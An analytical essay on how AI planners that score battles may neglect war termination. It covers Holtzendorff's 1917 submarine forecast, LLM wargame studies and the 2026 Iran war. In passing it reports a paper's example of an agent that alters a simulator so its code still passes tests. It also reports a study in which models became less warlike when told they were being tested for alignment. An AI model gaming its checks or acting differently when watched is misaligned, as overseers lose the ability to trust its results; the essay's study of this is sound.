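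The timing of the points also matters. If the planner awards 5 points for each month of stable government, as in the river port example, instead of 300 at the end, the early months lose little to discounting. With a factor of 0.95 per month, the stream is worth about 91 points today, and Slow wins by 121 to 107. With a daily factor of 0.99, Fast still wins.

Designers have some good reasons to discount. Discounting keeps scores finite when a problem has no fixed end, and it can make training easier. But the chances of 0.2 and 0.5 in the example already allow for the possibility that the peace will fail, so a planner that also discounts the settlement because five-year forecasts are unreliable counts the same uncertainty twice.

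### When victory and settlement go together

Leaving out the settlement does no harm if the plan that is best in battle is also best for the peace. Suppose Fast and Slow exchanged their chances of leaving a stable country, perhaps because a short war destroys less and leaves the enemy's officials in office. With the settlement included, Fast would then score 232.5 and Slow 134, so a planner that scored only the battle would still choose the better plan. In general, the omission changes the decision only when the other plan's added chance of leaving a stable country, multiplied by the value of that outcome, exceeds its disadvantage in battle.

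It would be convenient if past wars could show which case is normal. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a correlation between a proxy and the real aim does not establish that maximizing one will maximize the other. Suppose that a human staff has drawn up three plans, the best of which is Slow, and a computer then searches thousands more and finds Fast:

| Plan | Found by | Battle score | Chance of winning and a stable country | Score with the settlement |
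|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | Staff | 60 | 0.10 | 90 |
| Cautious | Staff | 75 | 0.30 | 165 |
| Slow | Staff | 80 | 0.45 | 215 |
| Fast | Computer | 90 | 0.19 | 147 |

Among the staff's own plans, a better battle score always comes with a better chance of peace, perhaps because good logistics help with both. Choosing by battle score therefore gives the staff their best plan. The computer's wider search works as intended, but it finds a plan that doesn't fit this pattern. The same rule selects that plan, and the result is 68 points worse.

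In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) develop a general version of this argument. Under the conditions they assume, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for good outcomes does worse than one that acts without any information. Limited optimization can do better than either, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". In one of their examples, an agent managing power-grid software must reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

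Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that an agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. This is too pessimistic for war planning, since if a working court is valuable in one town, a planner can infer that one would be valuable in the next. They also analyse a case in which similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that this would probably not remove the difficulty. But their argument is about agents far more capable than a program that ranks invasion routes.

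Whether more search helps or hurts may depend on where exceptionally high scores come from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often extreme values occur in the real aim and in the proxy's error. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If extreme values are more common in the real aim, optimizing the proxy remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. For a campaign planner, an extreme error might come from a plan that exploits a gap in the simulator or wins by flattening a city whose people the score does not count.

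*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in one common training method, even a reward that ranks behaviours in the wrong order can be harmless or helpful. So an incomplete objective is a reason to check a planner's choices against the settlement, but not proof that they are bad.

### Admiral Holtzendorff's five months

People made plans like this long before computers. On 22 December 1916, Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of the German admiralty staff, sent Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg a memorandum arguing that submarines should sink merchant ships around Britain without restriction. If the campaign began by 1 February, he wrote, Britain would have to ask for peace within five months, before the summer harvest.

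He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected unrestricted submarine warfare to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months, and to frighten away another 1.2 million tons, two-fifths of the roughly 3 million tons of neutral shipping. Britain would lose 4.2 million tons in all, or 39 percent of the total, and he predicted that its sea trade would fall by the same percentage. Under the existing restrictions, submarines would sink 400,000 tons a month and trade would fall by only about 18 percent, which he thought Britain could endure.

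Holtzendorff's forecast of sinkings was very accurate, but Britain did not ask for peace. Herwig reports in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that the submarines sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 tons a month in the next two. The total for the first five months was just over 3 million tons, as Holtzendorff had promised.

Holtzendorff had counted ships, but the British government could decide what the remaining ships carried. Britain needed 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could deliver. The government gave grain priority, mixed other flours into wheat bread and had farmers plough up grassland. It also organized convoys, which Holtzendorff had dismissed as easy targets. Herwig describes the British economy as far more elastic than the precise machine German planners had imagined.

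Holtzendorff wanted to avoid war with the United States if possible, but he expected American troops and money to make little difference before Britain gave in. He thought Washington would then support the peace so that it could resume normal trade. The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and part of his forecast seemed right at first, since only 225,000 American soldiers had landed in France by the end of the year. By the summer of 1918, however, half a million were at the front and 10,000 more were arriving every day. Holtzendorff had arranged for crews to damage German ships interned in American ports so that they would be out of service in the critical months, but almost half of the soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to France crossed in such ships.

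His mistake differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because peace was the purpose of his plan and he gave a date for it. But he assumed that a 39 percent fall in trade would make Britain give in, which his tonnage figures could not test. He also had no estimate of Germany's position if Britain was still fighting in August with the United States on its side. In the terms of the Fast plan, he calculated the cost of the battle carefully, put the chance of peace close to 1 and counted only the first five months.

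The assumption did not look absurd at the time. In April 1917 Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that the Germans would win unless Britain could stop the losses soon. Herwig also blames the small size of the German force, which averaged only 32 submarines on patrol, so a larger campaign might have succeeded. Holtzendorff believed the alternative was a war of exhaustion that Germany would lose, which made a gamble more attractive.

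The numbers also affected the debate in Berlin. Opponents of the plan, including the sociologist Max Weber and the treasury secretary, Karl Helfferich, mostly challenged the navy's calculations. Herwig argues that by doing so they accepted the admiral's terms for the debate, and other options dropped out of the discussion. A staff with an AI planner could do the same if the software scores every plan and the officers spend the meeting arguing about whether a score should be 88 or 90 rather than considering other options.

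### Would a language model add the peace unasked?

The theorems apply less directly to a language model that drafts a plan in words. Its training data contain a great deal about Iraq, so if an officer asks for an invasion plan, the model may well add an unrequested section on governing the country. Denzel reports that the models at US Forces Japan readily produced a task for every problem, which makes this plausible.

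But the 2003 plan for Iraq also had a postwar section, Phase IV, and it had little effect on the forces or their route. Likewise, adding ten pages on reconstruction to the Fast plan would leave its chance of a stable country at 0.2 unless those pages changed what the army did. A useful postwar section would change the forces, the timing or the targets, for example by reserving a brigade to police the capital, delaying the final attack until the police commanders had agreed to stay, or taking a power station off the target list.

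No published study seems to have measured whether the postwar sections that language models write have this effect. The nearest evidence is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of mission analysis built mainly by researchers at Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge. The researchers gave twenty language models files on ten invented crises and had each model write a brief. Another model graded the briefs against a total of 1,257 points that military planners had drawn up. The best model got 62 percent of them right.

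About six in ten failures were omissions, and few were false statements. The models satisfied 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when they had to infer it. They did best on the limits their orders placed on them, at 72 percent. They did much worse on the steps that required looking ahead, scoring 38 percent on the decisions the operation would force and 31 percent on the information the commander would need to make them.

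One crisis involved an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba, with separate planning for possible regime change. The graders wanted the brief to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban government's hold on power. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for releasing evidence of its killings in another, but it never connected them. A campaign plan could fail in the same way if its postwar section accurately described the need for police but its section on forces assigned none.

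The study can't show whether such a planner would leave out the settlement, because it covers mission analysis, which comes before a staff chooses forces and targets. The prompt listed twelve topics for the brief but did not include termination criteria or a postwar phase. It also told the models to use only the documents provided, which would discourage them from bringing in lessons from Iraq. The 3,000-word limit probably caused some omissions, since most models scored higher without it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs for comparison, so the results do not show that officers would have left out less.

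A fairly simple, direct test would be to have a model write the same campaign plan many times, with half of the prompts asking for combat operations only and the other half also asking for a postwar section. Researchers could then compare the forces, timetables and target lists. If these were the same in both groups, the postwar section would have had no effect on the combat plan. If they differed, the researchers would still have to judge whether the changes were likely to help.

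Even a model that plans carefully for the aftermath may have little influence on the final plan if a simulator with a score like COA-GPT's chooses among its drafts. Suppose the model writes 100 plans, all with a postwar section, and 20 of them hold back a brigade to guard ministries and courts. The simulator would probably rank most of those 20 low, and the commander would receive a plan that has a long postwar section but sends every brigade to the front.

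## Do language models end wars when a simulation lets them?

A language model that writes well about peace in a plan may not choose peace when it has to act. Researchers have studied how models act by having them play national leaders in simulated conflicts, choosing actions turn by turn against an opponent. In some of these games, the models can concede, withdraw or make peace.

### No concessions in 21 games

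In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Each side also announced what it meant to do, and could lie about it.

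Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint, the mildest, to steps such as proposing a ceasefire or withdrawing 50 kilometres behind the border. No model chose any of the eight in any game, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of cases. Payne counts this option as the status quo, but it could also mean giving up ground for a side that had advanced, so the count of zero concessions depends partly on that classification.

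Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game are another possible explanation.

### How the game rewarded escalation

Payne gave each option a number, hidden from the models, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' numbers. If the opponent launched a full-scale conventional assault (80), a side that responded with large military exercises (40) was 40 points behind. A side that stopped fighting and proposed a ceasefire (−15) was 95 points behind and lost more than twice as much territory. Its forces suffered lighter losses, but it could not get a deal because the game had no rule for accepting one. A game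 could end only in total victory, surrender or mutual nuclear destruction, or at the turn limit.

The briefings also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect. In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win an entire mining concession. In a third, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership, and Goemans expects leaders who face such punishment to fight on. A person trying to win these games might also have conceded nothing, but the study had no human players for comparison.

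But the rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 often acted against its own interests under them. In games without a deadline, it held back, fell behind and lost all four against the other models. If it was willing to lose ground to avoid escalation, it is odd that it never made even a symbolic concession. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went further than hinting at nuclear use, and the game ran for the full 40 turns with one side slightly ahead. Two real governments in that position might have negotiated a border, but the simulation had no action for that.

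GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It won six of its eight deadline games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Before one such strike, on the last turn of the mining scenario, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". Nothing after turn 15 could change the result, just as nothing after day 60 counted in the river port example. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also reports that models were more likely to go to war when a game had a fixed number of periods, though that experiment was about starting wars.

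### A peace worth one point

*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player strategy game in which a match ends at once if one model proposes peace and the other accepts. The models accepted 1 of 14 peace proposals and 3 of 46 ceasefire proposals. A ceasefire banned conventional attacks for three turns but still let either side launch a nuclear bomb at an extra cost, so a player had good reason to distrust it.

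A win earned three points, while peace earned each side one. *Age of LLM* treats refusing peace as a reasonable bet for a model that thinks it can still win. In fact, the scoring makes agreement almost impossible. If a loss earns nothing and the match would otherwise produce a winner, a player should accept peace only if its chance of winning is below one in three. Both players can't be below one in three at once, so if they agree on the odds, at least one of them should always refuse. The table also shows what would happen if peace earned each side two points:

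| A's chance of winning | A's expected points from fighting | B's expected points from fighting | Who gains from peace at 1 point each? | Who gains from peace at 2 points each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither | Both |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Neither | Both |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 | Only B | Only B |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | Only B | Only B |

In the bargaining model of war, fighting reduces what the two sides have to divide, but in this game the players get three points in total if they fight and only two if they make peace. The 13 failed proposals are therefore weak evidence about how inclined models are to make peace. If peace gave each player two points, a model that kept refusing it in an even match would be making a mistake, and researchers could learn from that.

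### Fourteen days and one week

Earlier experiments also found little sign of models de-escalating conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each model ran ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The 27 possible actions included starting formal peace negotiations. No model showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the 14 days in any scenario.

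Rivera and colleagues measured hostility, however, not whether a war ended. Their escalation score gave −2 points for starting peace negotiations, the same as for a trade agreement or a high-level visit, and +4 for a defence agreement. A nation that opened talks with its enemy and signed a defence agreement with a friend on the same day would score +2, which counts as escalation. In the invasion scenario, the researchers also described the invader as wanting to expand to its historic borders by all available means. The simulation's fourteen days may be too short to end such a war, but they found longer runs too expensive.

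Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may escalate partly because scholars of international relations have written more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate. They did not test this idea, but if it is right, the models may have picked up from their training text the same neglect of war endings that Foster and Brewer complained about in 1976.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, asked players to "Describe your Desired End State" on the response form for both moves of a wargame. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each version of the setup. In the first move, teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon that defended American ships. In the second, they chose a response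 after the weapon had killed Chinese fishermen.

The published results compare how often humans and models chose each of 21 actions, such as holding fire or using diplomacy. GPT-3.5 statistically matched the experts on 16 of these actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But the results do not cover the end states, so we don't know whether the models described a lasting settlement or only the ships' return home, or whether their actions fitted the end states they wrote. The game could not show whether those actions would have worked, because the second move began with the same incident whatever a team had chosen in the first, and the planning horizon was one week.

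Lamparth and colleagues described all the players on a team as strict pacifists in some runs and as aggressive sociopaths in others, but the models' choices did not differ significantly. A planner using such a model to predict when an enemy would accept terms might get the same answer for a leader desperate for peace and one willing to sacrifice the country. The newer models Payne tested did distinguish between opponents and often predicted their moves well. Their predictions were worse near deadlines, when GPT-5.2 suddenly became much less restrained.

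### What models weigh before a war

Experiments on starting wars can show which forecasts influence a model most. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. Each of the five scenarios included seven forecasts with two possible values each, which gave 128 combinations per scenario. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers.

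High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high probability of quick victory raised it by 23. Universal international condemnation lowered it by 9, heavy military deaths by 8, a severe economic shock by 7 and heavy civilian deaths by 6. Chupilkin repeated one scenario with four other models. Domestic support raised the score for all four. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored invasion lower when victory was likely, while the other three scored it higher.

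One of the scenarios closely resembles Iraq in 2003. The plan is to seize the capital within weeks, topple the regime and install an interim authority to oversee a political transition. The model receives forecasts of quick victory and of deaths in the first month, but none of whether the transition will succeed. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much weight the model would give to the aftermath, and doesn't show that the weight is zero. A staff that briefed a model this way would list both the earlier Fast and Slow plans as likely to win, without showing that Slow had the better chance of leaving a stable country. Adding an eighth forecast, such as the chance of a stable government after two years, would double the number of combinations but would measure the missing weight directly.

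In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The experiment used 32 combinations of five forecasts, with ten runs of each. For 17 of the 20 models, probability of success had the largest effect. The stated purpose of the war was to make another government change its policy, so "success" could have meant a political result and not just a military one. Again, none of the forecasts covered what would follow.

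Chupilkin then repeated every run with one extra sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start the war fell from 21 to 7, and civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models. Civilian victims became the largest factor mainly because the probability of success and domestic support mattered less, as the relative weight of civilian victims did not clearly rise across the models as a whole. A model may therefore seem more peaceful when it knows someone is testing its values than it would in a headquarters, and it could also seem more willing to accept a settlement.

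### Models that draft peace terms

Researchers have also asked models to work on peace directly. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, has built several tools for this. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* used a language model to explore possible settlements between Russia and Ukraine. The researchers gave the model data selected with the help of scholarship on peace negotiations and had it retrieve relevant documents before answering. They found it could quickly identify and summarize the main documents bearing on a possible agreement.

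Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that researchers at the lab also trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position. They use it to look for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire. This work belongs to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, a project that divides a settlement into 20 items covering territory, security, economic conditions and justice. In CSIS's *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, users combine such items into a draft agreement and assess whether it would last. For instance, they can include terms that return Russia's frozen assets or spend them on rebuilding Ukraine, and terms that require trials for war crimes.

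The project aims for an agreement that keeps every important party above a minimum level of satisfaction. Suppose one draft is worth 90 points to Russia and 30 to Ukraine, while another is worth 55 to each. The first has the higher total, but with a minimum of 50 only the second is acceptable. Unlike COA-GPT's score, this objective requires a planner to consider what the enemy would accept.

A draft that satisfies both sides when they sign can still fail because of the commitment problem. A model trained on treaties learns from terms that governments accepted, but a mediator also needs to know which offers they rejected and why. A tool's judgment that a draft would last is only a forecast. These projects are good evidence that a model can help people find and compare terms, but much weaker evidence that its terms would end a war.

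Checking a human proposal may be a more realistic use. Jensen and Atalan (2025), in *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, compared Trump's plan with terms that experts on the war had considered plausible in earlier surveys. Their wider series combines such surveys with a model trained on past peace negotiations. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* recommends using AI to support mediators while leaving political judgment and trust-building to people. It also calls for tests designed for mediation and a narrow trial of a scenario tool, which suggests that the case for these systems is still based more on their potential than on measured results.

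Mediators would also need to know whether a model treats the parties alike. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* tested eight models. Some tended to choose escalation, while others, including Claude and GPT models, chose to reduce the intensity of a conflict, which is evidence that at least some models can de-escalate. But all eight recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. If a model has a similar bias when it drafts peace terms, it could misjudge what each side should concede.

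The CSIS tools draft a settlement after a person has decided to offer one, while the models in Payne's games had to make that decision themselves in the middle of a war and had no way to agree on terms. A better experiment would add a list of negotiable terms to a game like Payne's, let either side propose a package on any turn, and reward both for a peace that lasted. The game would have to continue after the signing so that a player could break the agreement, and researchers should not tell the models in the prompts that their values are being tested. If the models settled under those rules, the original rules would probably explain much of their refusal to concede. If they kept fighting when a deal was clearly better for both sides, Payne's suggestion that training is responsible would become more plausible, though researchers would still need to compare models with different training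 to confirm it.

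## What does the 2026 war with Iran show about AI-aided campaigns?

Language models played the leaders in the simulations, but people led every government in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. AI helped American staffs choose what to bomb. US forces struck targets at a pace that older methods could not have matched, yet nine months later the war had no settlement. The campaign may have failed to end the war for reasons unrelated to software, so judging AI's effect requires knowing which decisions it had a part in.

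### Nine months of strikes and pauses

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began at 1:15 a.m., according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. In the first 24 hours, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The first day's strikes also hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 150 people. This targeting error, apparently caused by outdated intelligence, was not a failure of war termination.

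On 1 March President Trump said the war would take "four weeks – or less", the news site NOTUS reported. A week later Iran's leading clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. American forces hit about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, about 460 a day, and then about 280 a day after that. By the time the fighting stopped on 8 April, they had carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Over the same 39 days Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, noted in June that the Iranian government was still in place and still had a "stranglehold" over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil.

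Qatar and Pakistan brokered a memorandum of understanding in June that held for only a few weeks. On 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to more talks (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). American aircraft then bombed Iran's southern coast for two weeks, until Trump ordered a pause on 24 July. In November, days of Iranian talks with Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough (Al-Monitor, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026). A senior official in Tehran said that Washington had not met Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait (International Business Times, *U.S.-Iran Negotiations Hit a Snag*, 2026).

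On 5 December the two sides were still trading strikes, though less often. ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran's offer to end the war, based on the June memorandum, still stood.

### What the war was for

In his address on the first night, published in full in Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), Trump promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop its allied armed groups from attacking others, and ensure that it never obtained a nuclear weapon. He then told Iranians, "When we are finished, take over your government." Two days later he gave four objectives, which did not include a change of government. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that whatever happened to the regime was "incidental".

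The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) collects a month of official statements to show that the aims never changed. They overlap a good deal, but they are not the same:

| Speaker and date | Missiles and factories | Navy | Air force | Allied armed groups | Nuclear weapon | Who governs Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
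| Trump, 28 February | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Iranians should take over |
| Trump, 2 March | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hegseth, 10 March | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rubio, 30 March | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | As the reason for the rest | No |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said "you should write them down" when he introduced his list of war aims. The list included Iran's air force, which Trump had not mentioned, but omitted the armed groups that Trump had named.

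Most of these aims are to destroy something, so a staff can count its progress. Central Command's fact sheet listed totals for targets struck and for ships damaged or sunk. On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the administration defined success as reaching its military objectives, and Rubio said on 30 March that meeting them would achieve "the purpose of this operation". By that standard, the United States could finish its war without Iran agreeing to anything.

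The nuclear aim doesn't fit the standard, because bombs can wreck an enrichment plant but no commander can report on a given day that Iran will never have a weapon. Preventing that permanently would take an agreement Iran kept, a government that did not want the bomb, or an indefinite readiness to attack again. Vance called the nuclear aim the president's primary objective, and it was also the one that most needed a political settlement.

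None of the lists in the table includes keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, which became the main object of the fighting by the summer, though General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave movement through the strait as one reason for attacking Iran's navy. The administration seemed surprised when Iran closed the strait, but American contingency planners had expected it, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations.

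Officials also differed on who should rule Iran. Hegseth said the war was not aimed at regime change, while Trump said he would like to see regime change. On 5 March, Trump said he should be involved in choosing the next leader and ruled out Mojtaba Khamenei, as Fortune (2026) reported. The clerics chose Khamenei three days later.

### Plans for the day after

Very little planning for the aftermath is on the public record. Four officials briefed on the war told The Intercept that even the classified briefings laid out no clear vision of what would follow (*Sources Briefed on Iran War Say U.S. Has No Plans*, 2026). One described the approach as "bomb them until they're less of a threat". According to two of them, Rubio said in the briefings that the United States might support Iranians if a chance for democracy arose but was mainly focused on degrading Iran's military power.

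These critics spoke anonymously in the first week, and there may have been plans they had not seen. Outsiders learned much of what Central Command had planned for Iraq only years after the invasion. But some of the war's supporters had the same complaint. Middle East Forum's *The Unwritten War* sets aside whether the war should have been launched, says Trump has the tools and leverage to win it, and concludes that "what he needs is the plan".

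On 3 March Trump said that someone from within the regime might be best to take over, but that "most of the people we had in mind are dead" and that a second group might be dead too (Newsday (2026)). His model was Venezuela, where US forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro in January and Washington then worked through Delcy Rodríguez, which he called "the perfect scenario". If his account is right, the campaign killed the people its intended political outcome depended on, which is the danger of striking a leadership that may later have to make peace. Iran still signed the June memorandum under its new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. But Foreign Minister Araghchi said in December that he had still not met Khamenei, so a mediator might reasonably wonder how far Araghchi could commit him.

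The people who chose the war also had access to an accurate forecast, as their counterparts did in 2003. In February the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the US intelligence agencies, judged that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if Iran's leaders died. It expected Iran's establishment to preserve continuity and saw no united opposition ready to take over. Price and Jalonick (2026) reported this in *U.S. intel assessment* the day after Mojtaba Khamenei's selection bore it out.

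### What AI did in the campaign

American staffs used AI to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons sent on a mission, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) adds that Maven helped them choose which weapon to use on each target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, reports that Anthropic's Claude provided a "reasoning layer" within Maven. It also reports that AI was used defensively, to get intelligence to aircrews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time this took from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

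AI can greatly reduce the labour that targeting takes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

Little else is on record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised "advanced AI tools" on 11 March and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but he named no system (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

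All of these tasks begin after someone has decided what the war is for. Nobody has shown that AI proposed the war, set its aims, drafted terms for Iran or advised on when to stop. Nor is there public evidence that software compared whole campaigns, as Thunderforge is meant to do. Even CSET's proposals for using such systems beyond targeting concern ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. The war is therefore a good test of AI-aided targeting within a campaign that people designed, but only an indirect test of an AI planner that designs one.

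### Did leaders mistake pace for progress?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the targeting systems encouraged leaders to treat the number of targets struck as a proxy for winning the war. He told O'Connor (2026), for the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised when Iran did not give in. He does not claim that the software malfunctioned.

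In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) blames an older habit, the US Air Force's obsession with tempo. Its targeting cycle has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. AI can speed up the cycle, but no step covers whether the enemy's government is closer to accepting terms. Arquilla says the Air Force aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision. In the opening weeks of the war with Iran, the average was about 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes each.

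That last figure exaggerates the rush, because it assumes staffs considered one target at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would each have had almost an hour per target. Arquilla's evidence also concerns mistaken strikes more than the failure to end the war. A slower staff might have spared the school in Minab but still had no terms to offer Tehran.

Officials' statements give some support to Feldstein's reading. On 11 March, when American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces then hit about 7,500 more. Trump may have been exaggerating, but a staff that can find new targets this quickly never has to reach the end of its list, so it has less occasion to ask what the strikes are achieving.

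In July the target list did run short. O'Connor treats this as a sign of the same problem, but Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), based on a report by Axios, gives a fuller and more mixed account. Cooper told Washington that two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, and that most of the targets for that limited campaign were gone. He saw no purpose in continuing without a decision to resume major combat and attack the remaining 20 percent of Epic Fury's original targets.

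So the United States had struck most of the targets on a list drawn up to protect shipping, not most of the possible targets in Iran, and the strait was still not open. Feldstein would predict this result. But Cooper noticed it within two weeks and recommended a halt, which a commander who mistook output for success would not have done. His advice, a shortage of air-defence interceptors and a visit to Tehran by Omani negotiators all influenced Trump's decision to pause.

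### Would the war have gone differently without AI?

The other explanation is that American leaders chose a war without settled aims, and would have done so whatever technology they had. Most of the evidence that can be dated supports this explanation. Trump called for an uprising on the first night and dropped the idea from his objectives within two days, before anyone could have learned much from the pace of the strikes. The intelligence assessment was finished before the bombing began. In the first days, The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported complaints from Trump's supporters that the reasons for the war conflicted.

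American commanders have run out of targets before. O'Connor compares Cooper's report with remarks by General Curtis LeMay in the Korean War and by Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. According to the subtitle of Arquilla's essay, strategic air power, "even AI-aided, failed yet again". If bombing alone failed to produce settlements before AI, its failure to produce one in 2026 needs no special explanation.

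As a rough estimate, if the older methods had allowed 100 targets a day, a tenth of Maven's first-day figure, striking 13,000 would have taken 130 days and lasted until early July. The real difference would have been smaller, because the pace fell after the first day and also depended on aircraft and bombs. With a slower campaign, Iran would have kept more of its missiles for longer, and the Americans would have had more time to reconsider. But whether they finished the target list in April or July, they would have faced the same government and still had to decide what to ask of it.

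AI could have contributed to the war less directly, by making a short war look more likely. Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, and Trump expected to finish in four weeks. If prewar briefings used the speed of targeting to support that forecast, AI helped cause the war, even though no program recommended it. Nobody has published such a briefing, and historians cannot settle the point until they see what the president heard in February.

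Venezuela is evidence that AI-aided operations need not neglect the political result. CNAS lists it among the places where AI has supported real operations, and Washington had someone to deal with there soon after the raid. The raid was far smaller than the war with Iran, and the arrangement may not last. Still, similar tools were used in both, and the outcomes differed greatly, partly because of who was left in office.

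### The case that the campaign worked

Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. The evidence for this includes a fall of 90 percent in Iranian missile attacks and 83 percent in drone attacks by 10 March, according to Caine. A month into the war, American sources estimated that a third of Iran's missile arsenal was destroyed and that another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried (Sullivan 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). A government that wanted only a weaker Iran could declare that it had reached its military end state and leave the rest to diplomats.

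But by July US aircraft were bombing Iran again. The US could keep striking whenever Iran recovers without reaching a settlement, but only if it had enough munitions. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) reports that stocks of both interceptors and long-range missiles are depleted. At the Doha Forum in December, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, called a diplomatic settlement the "only way" to reopen the strait and keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

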